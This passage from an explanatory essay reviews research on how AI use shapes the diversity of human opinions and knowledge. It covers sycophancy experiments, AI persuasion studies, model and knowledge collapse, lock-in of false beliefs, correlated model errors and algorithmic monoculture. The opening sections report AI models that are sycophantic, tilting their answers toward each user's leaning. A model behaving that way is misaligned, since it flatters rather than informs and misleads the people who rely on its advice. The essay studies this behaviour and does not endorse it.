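The more sycophantic AI left the gap almost unchanged. People who used it ended up further apart than those who used the less sycophantic AI, but no further apart than people who had no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the participants' standard opening messages to 102 other models. All of them favoured the user's leaning, but about three-quarters did so less strongly than the standard AI in the experiment, and there was no upward trend after 2024. Participants rated the more sycophantic AI as slightly less useful, so companies may gain little by making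 their models more sycophantic.

### What the experts expected

Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, to predict the result. Of these, 84.7% correctly predicted that the AI would be sycophantic. On the assumption that it was, 82.3% expected it to make choices diverge, even if only slightly. Only 10% expected convergence at least as large as the experiment found.

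Most experts were therefore wrong about the direction, but they did not necessarily expect a large effect. The 110 who also made predictions for individual tasks expected the gap to widen by 0.08 standard deviations on average. The survey also defined sycophancy and asked about it before asking about divergence. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that this may have led some experts to predict more divergence.

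### How an AI can agree with everyone and still draw them together

An AI can lean towards each user and still give both sides much the same information. In the model that Conlon and Schwardmann use to explain their result, the AI has its own estimate s of the best choice. It shifts this estimate by an amount β towards the user's leaning, so person i receives the message

m_i = s + βd_i

where d_i is 1 for people who lean up and −1 for people who lean down. People know that AIs flatter, so they subtract the amount b that they expect. They then average the result with their own initial view μ_i, giving the AI a weight of w:

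a_i = (1 − w)μ_i + w(m_i − bd_i)

If the two people start a distance Δμ apart, the conversation changes the gap between them by

w[2(β − b) − Δμ]

Suppose one person would choose 20 on a scale from 0 to 100 and another would choose 80. The AI's own estimate is 50, but it flatters each person by shifting its answer 10 points toward their view, so it recommends 40 to the first and 60 to the second. Each person then averages their own view with what they take the AI's estimate to be. If they expect the flattery, they both take the estimate to be 50 and choose 35 and 65, which shrinks the gap between them from 60 points to 30. If they take the answers at face value, they choose 30 and 70, and the gap still shrinks to 40.

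People therefore move closer together as long as each recommendation lies between the two starting positions, even if they don't recognize the flattery. In this example, the gap would grow only if the AI shifted its answer by more than 30 points beyond what people expected.

The experiment offers some support for this account. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the standard AI, so the conversations conveyed useful information. Choices converged more when the AI stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing considerations. They did not converge more when people chatted longer, which suggests that extra time to think was not the main cause.

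It is less clear that people correct for flattery. Among those who used AI at least once a week, the gap shrank by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 among less frequent users. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that frequent users know how much flattery to expect. But frequent users may instead trust AI more, which would raise w in the model and have much the same effect.

The experiment measured people's choices but did not compare their reasons. The standard AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the person's leaning, so people on opposite sides heard rather different reasons even as their choices converged. People on the same side probably heard similar reasons. Sycophancy might therefore preserve some differences between the two sides while making the arguments within each side more uniform.

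### Changing one's mind and becoming more alike

Most studies of argument with AI measure how many people change their opinions. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 students discuss with a chatbot whether economic growth helps protect the environment. The chatbot, built on the older model GPT-3.5, argued both sides, opposed whatever the student said, or supported it.

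Of the students who talked to the opposing chatbot, 59% (16 of 27) changed their opinion, compared with 31% (9 of 29) for the balanced chatbot and 33% (9 of 27) for the supportive one. The groups were small, but the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. The paper's summary also describes the difference between the opposing and supportive chatbots as significant, but its main text does not, and the counts give a p-value of about 0.06. A move from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change. A third of students changed their opinion after hearing only support, which suggests that some would have answered differently the second time anyway.

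None of these percentages measures whether the students became more alike. At the start, 42 students supported the statement and 37 opposed it. An opposing chatbot argues against the statement with supporters and for it with opponents, so students may switch sides in both directions and leave the group as divided as before.

The table shows three ways a conversation with an AI could change the opinions of 100 hypothetical people, half of whom start out for a policy and half against it. For the last column, "for" counts as 1, "not sure" as 0 and "against" as −1.

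| What happens | People who change | For / not sure / against | Effective number, order two | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | – | 50 / 0 / 50 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| The AI opposes everyone, and 30 people on each side switch | 60 | 50 / 0 / 50 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| The AI opposes everyone, and 30 people on each side become unsure | 60 | 20 / 60 / 20 | 2.3 | 0.63 |
| The AI argues for the policy with everyone, and 30 opponents switch | 30 | 80 / 0 / 20 | 1.5 | 0.80 |

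The effective number falls most in the case where the fewest people change their minds. The choice of measure matters in the case where people become unsure. The group then holds three positions instead of two, so its effective number rises even though its members are closer together on the scale.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), 48% of people who opposed a position came to support it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers limited its output to what a human could produce. If one popular model argued this persuasively for the same side with everyone, opinions would converge quickly.

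AIs that take different sides can make people's opinions diverge. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people discussed US defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same facts, but one framed them in favour of lower spending and another in favour of higher. On average, people's preferences moved in the direction of their chatbot's framing, so the views of these two groups diverged. However, about a third of conservatives who talked to the chatbot favouring lower spending, and over half of liberals who talked to the one favouring higher spending, became firmer in their original view. Wise and colleagues call the study exploratory, and their analysis left out 178 people who did not finish the study. In another experiment, *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), voice conversations with an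 AI shifted people's opinions even when the AI had no instructions to persuade, and the direction of the shift depended on the position the AI took.

Defending their own view against an AI seems to bring people on opposing sides closer. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue for or against their own view of a political issue, either with an AI or alone in an essay. Those who defended their own view against the AI moved 0.43 standard deviations further towards the other side than those who defended it in an essay. Those who argued against their own view moved no further with an AI than in an essay. These results suggest that the AI's objections moved people more than the act of arguing did, but the comparison is rough because only 58 people wrote essays.

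In *DeliberationBench* (2026), about 44% of the Americans who discussed policy questions with a language model said it had changed their views, and opinions moved much as they do when citizens meet to deliberate. Such changes don't necessarily make people's opinions more alike. If everyone's support for a policy rose by one point on a ten-point scale, the average would rise, but people would disagree as much as before.

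*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured how far each person's priorities among basic values lay from their group's average. Immediately after people talked to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, their priorities had shifted towards personal concerns, but this spread had not clearly changed relative to a comparison group. At a later test, the spread had fallen by between 8% and 22% in the three AI groups and risen by 11.5% in the comparison group. The difference from the comparison group was clear for ChatGPT and Gemini but not for Claude. Part of that difference came from the unexplained rise in the comparison group, so the finding needs replication.

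Conversations with an AI may also affect how people argue with each other afterwards. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) found that discussion brought the most extreme opinions in each group closer together, especially when members had prepared with an AI. In the study by Song and colleagues, students talked to a chatbot and then debated someone who disagreed with them. Those who had talked to the supportive chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of exchanges, compared with 31% for those who had talked to the opposing one. An AI that flatters people may make them more agreeable with the next person they meet, although polite agreement doesn't mean they have changed their minds.

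### An experiment on months of sparring

None of these studies measured how much arguments vary across a whole population after months of debating with an AI. The students in Jain and Wang's study debated throughout a term, but the study compared speaking with typing and did not test whether their arguments had become more alike by the end. The other experiments mostly cover a single conversation, or at most a few weeks.

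A suitable experiment would randomly assign whole schools to one of four kinds of weekly practice for six months. Assigning individual students would be a mistake, because those who argued with an AI would pass its objections on to classmates who had not.

| Group | Weekly practice on a new question |
|---|---|
| Alone | Write a case, then revise it without help |
| Human partner | Argue with a different classmate each week |
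| AI with its usual objections | Argue with an AI that chooses its own objections |
| AI with varied objections | Argue with the same AI, but software draws its objections at random from a large collection |

Every student would take a supervised test without AI at the start, after three and six months, and three months after the practice ended. In each test, they would argue one question they had practised and one new to everyone, then reply in writing to an unfamiliar objection. The practised question would show whether students had memorised the same replies, and the new one would show whether they had learned the same general way of arguing.

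The researchers would group claims by meaning, as Wright and colleagues did, without knowing which school each answer came from. They would then calculate the order-one effective number for each student, each school and each group of schools. Judges would score quality separately. People would also need to check the grouping by hand, because AI practice might make students phrase the same point more similarly, and software could then recognise matches more easily in the AI groups.

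If opposition makes people search for reasons, students in all three sparring groups should use more arguments on average than students who practised alone, and the total range of arguments should grow too. If shared objections matter more, students who faced the AI's usual objections would each know more arguments, but their arguments would overlap more with those of students at other schools. The group with varied objections would separate these effects, because it would face the same AI and as much opposition, but not the same list of objections.

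The experiment would need about 64 schools in each group, or 256 altogether, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between schools in two of the groups. Using the starting test to account for existing differences could reduce that number. The experiment could compare ways of practising, but students in every group would keep using AI at home, so it would probably understate how much AI has already changed the arguments of students who practise alone.

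## What happens when people and models learn from each other

Most of the experiments so far test how people respond to an AI that stays the same. Over several years, people also influence the models, because new models learn partly from text that people wrote with help from earlier ones. An argument can become common because a model gave it to many people, then stay common because the next model learned it from their writing. The earlier illustration of one AI and many people left out this effect of people on later models.

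### Where variety leaves the loop and where it returns

| Step | What removes variety | What can bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train a model | Rare ideas appear too seldom for the model to reproduce them, and preference training favours common answers | Old archives, new human writing, training for variety |
| People ask the model | Many users get similar answers | Asking for alternatives, checking the answer |
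| People write and publish | Writers keep the model's reasons, even if they rephrase them | Personal experience, research, experiments |
| Developers select text for the next model | Filters keep typical text | Filters that test whether a text is correct |

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues found that when developers train models indiscriminately on the output of earlier ones, the rare parts of the original data disappear, an effect they named model collapse. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of the term in use, some conflicting. They argue that several of the best-known collapse scenarios rest on unrealistic assumptions and are easy to avoid.

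Adding fresh human text can reduce the loss of rare words when models learn from other models' output. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained a simple word-prediction model on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The model generated a text of the same length, which was used to train the next model, and this was repeated for 12 generations. The last text had only 20% as many rare words as the first. When 30% of the text in each generation came fresh from Darwin, the last text had 75% as many, although the fresh part alone would have supplied only 40%.

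Le's explanation treats fresh text and copying as two chances for a rare item to survive. If q is the share of rare items still present, then

q_next = φ + (1 − φ)σq

where φ is the chance that the fresh text contains an item and σ is the chance that copying preserves one that was there before. With φ at 0.40, a σ of about 0.78 would make q settle at the observed 75%. A modest supply of new writing goes a long way because copying keeps most items from one generation to the next, so each has to come back only occasionally.

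Selection can undo this. Le also ran the loop on a small pretrained language model without adding fresh text. After ten generations, 57% of the rare words were left when each generation learned from a random half of the previous one's output, but only 5% were left when it learned from the half the model rated most likely.

A model's answers can also influence later answers without retraining, because some AI systems look up documents before they answer. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates what happens when those documents are the model's own earlier answers. It gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about them. An AI-text detector would correctly classify the article as human-written, but the list of films would still come from ChatGPT.

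### Who still finds things out

A good AI gives people less reason to make the effort of finding new knowledge. In Le's theory, people who need a fact can find it themselves with effort c, or ask the AI with almost no effort and be right with probability a. A correct answer is worth 1. People who ask the AI then write down its answer, which becomes training text for the next model.

If people gain more by asking the AI than by finding out for themselves, more of them ask, the text the AI learns from contains less fresh knowledge, and the AI becomes less accurate. This continues until both options give the same gain, which happens when a = 1 − c, where a is the AI's accuracy and c is the effort of finding out. If that effort is 0.3, the AI ends up right only 70% of the time, and the average person gains 0.70, the same as before the AI existed. This is a version of Rogers' paradox, an older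 result in cultural evolution theory about copying that takes little effort. If 5% of facts change between model releases and copying is otherwise perfect, about 12% of the text must come from people who found things out for themselves to keep the AI at 70% accuracy.

Two changes to the model improve the outcome. If people differ in how hard they find research, those who find it hardest gain from the AI. And if users can check an answer at a cost of 0.05 and look further when it is wrong, the average gain rises to 0.93. Le derived these results mathematically and in simulations, without testing them on real users. They also apply better to facts than to arguments, because checking a tax rate is much easier than checking whether an answer leaves out the best argument against the tax.

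Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, start from the fact that people who study their own problems also add a little to shared knowledge. AI advice tailored to each person removes much of the reason to study. According to MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), this could gradually eliminate society's stock of useful general knowledge. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that popular accounts present this outcome as inevitable, when it occurs only if people's effort responds strongly to incentives and the AI's precision passes a threshold. Below that threshold, more precise AI brings real gains.

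### Why substitution can spread

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) simulates 1,000 people who learn a skill from one another. Some use AI as a complement, asking it for suggestions but doing the work themselves, while others use it as a substitute and let it do most of the work.

In each generation, people try to copy the most skilled person they can find, whose skill is z_best. A learner's new skill is a random draw:

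z ~ Gumbel(z_best − α, β)

The Gumbel distribution describes the best of several attempts and has a long tail of unusually good results. α is how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher, and β is how widely results vary. Innovation happens when a learner in the tail does better than the teacher, so it depends heavily on β.

In the main comparison, using AI as a complement reduces α by 20% and β by 5%, while using it as a substitute halves both. The average draw is z_best − α + 0.577β, and the best of N draws averages z_best − α + β(0.577 + ln N). With the paper's starting values, these formulas give the following results.

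| | No AI | Complement | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical shortfall, α | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Spread, β | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.25 |
| Average learner, compared with the teacher | −0.71 | −0.53 | −0.36 |
| Best of 1,000 learners, compared with the teacher | +2.74 | +2.76 | +1.37 |

Substitution spreads because the average substitute user does best. After each round, person i meets a random person k and adopts k's way of using AI with probability

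1 / (1 + e^(−δ(z_k − z_i)))

where δ, set at 10, is how strongly people respond to differences in skill. If k is ahead by 0.17, the average lead of substitute users over complement users, i switches about 85% of the time. In a mixed population everyone learns from the same top performer, so substitute users also benefit from discoveries that other people make.

Once everyone uses AI as a substitute, the best performer improves only half as much in each generation, so the next generation learns from a weaker teacher. Zhong and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times with 10% of people starting as substitute users, and 100 times with 10% starting as complement users. The substitute populations had higher median skill at first, but the complement populations overtook them after 18 generations.

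Complement use has a very small advantage over no AI, and that advantage depends on the chosen numbers. If complement use cut the spread by 6% instead of 5%, the best of 1,000 learners would gain 2.72, slightly less than without AI. The disadvantage of substitution is much larger, so a change this small wouldn't remove it.

### When competition between groups reverses this

Zhong and colleagues then divided the 1,000 people into three groups. One began with no AI users, one with 10% complement users, and one with 10% substitute users. People learned the skill only from their own group, but could copy how people in other groups used AI.

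In an example run where 85% of encounters were reserved for people's own groups, complement use took over all three groups. The group that used AI as a complement gradually outperformed the others, and outsiders who met its skilled members copied how they used AI. When anyone could meet anyone, substitution took over. A substitute user who enters a complement group learns from its excellent teachers and then outperforms most of its members, so the group keeps its advantage only if this rarely happens. In another 100 runs with different settings, complement use won only when more than about 90% of encounters were within groups.

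Few professions or schools are that isolated, so this is weak protection in practice. Zhong and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for the simulation's values of α and β. β measures how much people differ in skill, which is only loosely related to how many different ideas they have.

The simulation also assumes that AI helps people copy the best human but never finds anything better itself. This assumption matters more for Go and chess, where engines are stronger than every human and can keep improving the best players even if they all study the same moves. The simulation fits fields where progress still depends on an unusual person surpassing everyone else.

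### What people gain from rare knowledge

In Zhong's simulation, people copy whoever is most skilled and earn nothing extra for an unusual result. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, assumes that unusual results do earn extra. He represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, people either pay full price for a sample from the whole curve or buy a cheaper AI sample that leaves out the tails. Public knowledge is an estimate based on the latest 100 samples, and people are paid for how far their own sample moves that estimate towards the truth.

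Knowledge becomes more valuable as it becomes rarer, and people who notice this go back to looking for it. They notice late because they judge each kind of sample by its rewards in earlier rounds. With a 20% discount on AI samples, public knowledge ends up 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount. It ends up closer to the truth if people learn faster from past rewards.

The size of this result depends on two strong assumptions. First, the AI by default leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which is over 40% of the curve. If it left out only what lies beyond two standard deviations, the effect would be minimal. Second, new generations take the knowledge they inherit to be all there is, so their idea of what is rare shrinks too. Without the second assumption, the narrowing stops at the limits of what the AI covers.

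In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) consider how false beliefs can become permanent. In their theory, many people estimate the same quantity. Each keeps making their own measurements and also consults an AI, which pools their estimates to form its own. People treat the AI as an independent source, although its answer already contains their views. They therefore count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence, and the cycle repeats.

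If N − 1 people use the AI, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each person and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the AI, the group never settles on the truth when

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the group is at the threshold. Beyond it, confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only steadily, so new measurements soon stop mattering. An AI with a billion users need not be far past the threshold, because an AI that learns from more people would probably give each of them less weight. If the total weight on all users stays fixed at k, the condition becomes kλ₂ > 1, whatever the number of users.

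People come to agree on both sides of this threshold: below it, everyone's estimate approaches the truth, and above it, everyone becomes confident of the same wrong answer. The theory explains how people can come to agree on an answer the evidence doesn't support, but it is of little help with questions on which people could reasonably go on disagreeing.

| Theory | What people want | What rarity adds to the value of an idea | What protects the group |
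|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Higher skill now | Nothing | Strong boundaries between groups |
| Peterson | To improve public knowledge | More as the idea becomes scarcer | Noticing quickly what is missing |
| Qiu and colleagues | An accurate estimate | Nothing | Giving less weight to opinions the AI has recycled |

Zhong's conclusion that substitution spreads would be weaker if people were rewarded enough for unusual work, as chess players are when they surprise an opponent. Peterson's conclusion would be more pessimistic without such a reward, since people would have no reason to put extra effort into finding rare knowledge. The threshold of Qiu and colleagues does not depend on such rewards, because it comes from counting evidence twice. Students writing a graded essay about a tax are probably closer to Zhong's case, while researchers who gain credit for finding what others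 missed are closer to Peterson's.

### Evidence of lock-in

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in text, using GPT-4.1 Nano to play 100 people with views taken from Reddit and an authority that summarised those views and sent the summary back. The agents discussed four questions, including whether population decline is good for young people. On all four, their views converged near one end of the scale. The agents were copies of one model and received no new evidence, so they may have converged more easily than people would.

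The same paper looked for the effect in WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT over a year. The paper measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5.

The trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. This fits the theory, but a new version may also lead people to use the AI for different tasks. To reduce this problem, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users. On six measures, variety fell after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and it can't show that a new version learned its opinions from users of the old one.

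### Machine solutions in chains of people

An idea from a machine affects later generations only if people keep passing it on. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 177 people and 1,600 chains of eight players. Each player watched the previous player's route through a small network, then chose a route of eight moves, each of which gained or lost points. People tend to avoid routes that begin with a large loss, even when larger gains follow. In half the chains, the second player was a program that did not avoid such routes.

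In networks where this human habit lowered scores, the person after the program scored about 31 points more than they otherwise would have, roughly eight times the usual gain from one person to the next. The next person scored about 13 points more, which could have been due to chance, and later people had no advantage. Participants didn't know which routes came from the program, but they copied about 17% fewer moves from its routes than from human routes with the same score. The routes drifted back towards human habits, much as Bartlett's folk tales drifted towards what his readers expected.

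A later experiment found that people can keep passing on a strategy they learned from machines. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, put 1,155 people into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first eight players were machines that had learned to accept early losses for larger gains later. In nine of these 15 populations, at least one person in every later generation used the strategy. In the all-human populations, only one of 600 people discovered it.

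The main difference between the experiments was probably that learners in the second could choose their teacher. In the first, people saw one predecessor's route, whereas in the second they saw the scores of five players, and almost 87% chose the highest scorer. They also practised the strategy on four networks with their teacher's example. The strategy scored clearly higher, with a maximum of 2,650 points against 2,000 for the short-sighted approach.

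The machines first added variety, because almost everyone in the all-human populations used the short-sighted approach. But they also reduced the number of sources people learned from. By the last generation, every player's chain of teachers in the mixed populations began with a machine. Still, sharing a source did not guarantee that people played alike, since six of the 15 populations lost the machines' strategy.

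Arguing is more like the task in the first experiment, where people drifted back to familiar solutions, because arguments have no visible score. But the machine appeared only once in each experiment, while people can ask a language model every day. Brinkmann and colleagues also ran a simulation alongside the first experiment, in which regular contact with the machine could sustain the improvement.

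### Groups that mix people and AI

Shiiku and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, used stories to test continued contact between people and a model. They arranged participants in five-by-five grids, some with only people, some with only GPT-4o, and some with an equal number of each. All the grids began with the same story. In each of 25 rounds, a new participant at each position chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it.

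*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) reports that stories from the AI-only grids were more varied at first but became more alike over the rounds, and the mixed grids eventually overtook them in variety. The paper suggests that people brought in new elements while the AI preserved what was already there. This supports the idea that people can restore variety within the loop, but a different person joined at every step, and someone who had worked with the same AI for months might add less.

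In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), people and Gemini 2.5 agents searched for high-value answers in groups. People made more unique guesses when AI agents were present, and the agents used a wider range of words when people were present. Groups of people and AI found high-value answers faster than groups of only people or only AI. Groups that combined Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 also benefited from the mixture, but performed worse overall than groups of people and AI.

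### Partly connected groups and a shared model

Groups also differ in how much their members see of each other's work. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, had people combine ingredients to make a virtual remedy for a virus. Discoveries followed two separate paths, and the best remedies required combining the final products of both. Some groups of six worked together throughout. Others worked as three pairs that exchanged members twice, according to *Collective minds*.

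*The pitfalls of knowing more* (ASU News, 2016) reports that 58% of people in partly connected groups found the most complex remedies, while nobody in fully connected groups did. When everyone could see everyone else's results, the whole group soon followed whichever path looked better early on. Separate pairs could get further along different paths before they changed partners and combined them. Beheim suspects that something similar happened in Go, where variety fell as small communities merged.

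*Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) found that intermediate levels of fragmentation work best, since isolated groups can't combine what they know. *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves* adds that fully connected groups solve easier problems efficiently. Partial connection helps only when a problem has several promising paths that people need time to explore.

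Groups that never meet can make similar choices because they consult the same AI. Suppose three pairs of people each choose one of two paths at random. The chance that they explore both is 75%. If the AI recommends the same path to every pair, and each pair follows the recommendation 80% of the time and chooses at random otherwise, the chance falls to 27%. With 30 pairs, the chance would be about 96%, but on average only three pairs would take the path the AI didn't recommend. In a large population, that path would survive, but few people would be developing it.

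A model that learns from every group and advises all of them also weakens the protection that Zhong and colleagues found in group boundaries. The boundaries limit whom people copy, but the model carries ideas across them. That could spread a useful discovery quickly, and an AI that already had information about both paths might combine them itself. But if neither path is complete, the groups need time to work on them separately. They could develop their own ideas before consulting the AI, or use AIs that recommend different paths.

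## When lost variety does harm

Losing variety can leave a group better off, as when every doctor switches to the better of two drugs. The best-known argument that it can also do harm comes from farming. In a monoculture, the whole population relies on one variant or source, so a single flaw affects every member at once. The standard example is the maize blight that struck the United States in 1970.

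During the 1960s, US seed companies bred a trait called Texas male sterility into their hybrid maize. The plants made no fertile pollen, so the companies no longer had to pay workers to remove the tassels by hand. According to *Genetic Diversity, Conservation, and Utilization of Plant Genetic Resources*, these hybrids had all the characteristics growers wanted, resisted most common maize diseases, and came to cover more than 90% of the country's maize area. Then a race of fungus appeared that attacked plants with the trait. In 1970 it destroyed about 15% of the crop in the main maize-growing region, costing about a billion dollars.

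Growers had not chosen carelessly, because this race of the fungus was previously unknown (*Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens*). Planting several hybrids would have given little protection, because breeders had put the same trait into many lines. Losses almost disappeared in 1971, partly because ordinary maize seed still existed and growers could go back to it.

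The argument about AI has four steps:

1. Many people rely on a few AI models.
2. Those models make the same mistakes.
3. The people who rely on them therefore make the same mistakes.
4. The group can then no longer correct itself, because too few people disagree.

Sourati and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people use the same few models. Few people dispute this first step, but the other steps need evidence.

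### Whether models make the same mistakes

Models often give similar answers, but that does no harm when the answers are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked at models' wrong answers. In one set of results, from 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a second set, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Two models shared more mistakes if they came from the same company, or if both were very accurate, even when different companies had made them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

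Other researchers measure the correlation between errors. It is 1 if two models' errors always match and 0 if one model's errors give no clue to the other's. To see what a correlation means for a group, suppose n people estimate something, their errors have variance σ², and any two people's errors correlate at r. The error of their average then has variance

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m independent judges would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the group is worth:

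m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.1, m is 9.9. A million people would raise m only to about 10, because it can never exceed 1/r. m counts judges, so it differs from the effective number of ideas or moves.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models that judged whether one statement follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two answers. The three leading models it tested were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) had three older models forecast 568 events. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) covers trading signals for shares, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates.

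| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Independent judges they count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unanimously Bullish* | 3 models | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Spiro | 3 models | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 answers | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small models, each with 2 prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |

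Using models from different companies helps very little. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of seven companies, the panel was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, fewer than the full panel. Models may make the same mistakes partly because some questions are hard for all of them, but difficulty explained at most a third of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

People's errors also correlate, typically between 0.1 and 0.3, according to research that Spiro cites. At those correlations, the formula counts 1,000 people who have never used AI as between three and ten independent judges. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. People are more independent than models, but much less independent than the usual idea of a wise crowd implies.

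The formula can also understate the danger, because the average correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often everyone is wrong at once. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, and no two judges' errors are correlated. If the judges are fully independent, all three are wrong one time in eight. But the pairs would also be uncorrelated if either exactly one judge or all three were wrong every time, and then all three would be wrong one time in four. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind among 67 models. All of them failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. These shared failures are the closest parallel to the blight, though with only 17 of them, the size of the gap is uncertain.

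### Whether people take over the mistakes

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how an AI can help each person and still hurt the group. Suppose 1,000 people estimate how much money a tax will raise. Their errors are unrelated and have a typical size of 1. An AI's error has the same typical size and is unrelated to theirs. Each person gives the AI's estimate a weight w and their own a weight of 1 − w. Any two people's errors then correlate at

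r = w² / ((1 − w)² + w²)

If w is a quarter, r is 0.1, so the 1,000 people count as about ten independent people. Each person's typical error falls from 1 to 0.79, because the errors in two combined opinions partly cancel. But everyone's estimate now contains a quarter of the same error, which averaging across people doesn't remove, so the typical error of the group's average rises from 0.03 to 0.25.

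The result changes if people's errors were correlated to begin with.

| Correlation between people's own errors | Correlation between the AI's error and each person's | One person's typical error, without and with AI | Error of the group's average, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00, 0.79 | 0.03, 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.00, 0.79 | 0.45, 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.00, 0.84 | 0.45, 0.50 |

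A group whose members already make the same mistakes can gain from an AI that makes different ones, but it loses if the AI's mistakes resemble the group's.

Spiro's results suggest that AI models often share human forecasters' biases. Before ChatGPT appeared, forecasters on the website Metaculus overestimated the chance of technological events by an average of 25 percentage points, and the three models later overestimated it by the same amount. Across five subject areas, the size of the forecasters' bias and the size of the models' bias had a correlation of 0.87. Five is a very small sample, but the finding makes sense because models learn from the same articles and commentary that forecasters read. Someone who asks a model to check a forecast may therefore get an answer with the same mistake.

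Spiro also tested whether the forecasters had picked up errors from the models, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but they also moved towards what actually happened. After allowing for that, Spiro found no clear influence from the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule one out. The forecasters were also much more accurate than these older models and had little reason to defer to them. Someone who knows less about a subject, or who uses a better model, has more reason to defer to it.

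If people take over the models' mistakes, the group may fail to correct them, because people usually take agreement as a sign that a view is right. The Marquis de Condorcet put this idea into mathematics in 1785, proving that if voters judge independently and are each right more often than not, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Kohli shows that models fall far short of this independence. When all nine models in the test agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. The test counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. Still, a person who asks a second and third model for confirmation will feel much surer than the evidence justifies.

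### When a better tool leaves everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm, unlike the blight, can do harm without an unexpected shock, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its ranking. A firm can use its own evaluator, who ranks the candidates independently, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own evaluator might have preferred someone else.

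Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to a firm. An evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. In one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan study, a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Under that model, the average value of a firm's hire is as follows.

| | The other firm uses an evaluator | The other firm uses the algorithm |
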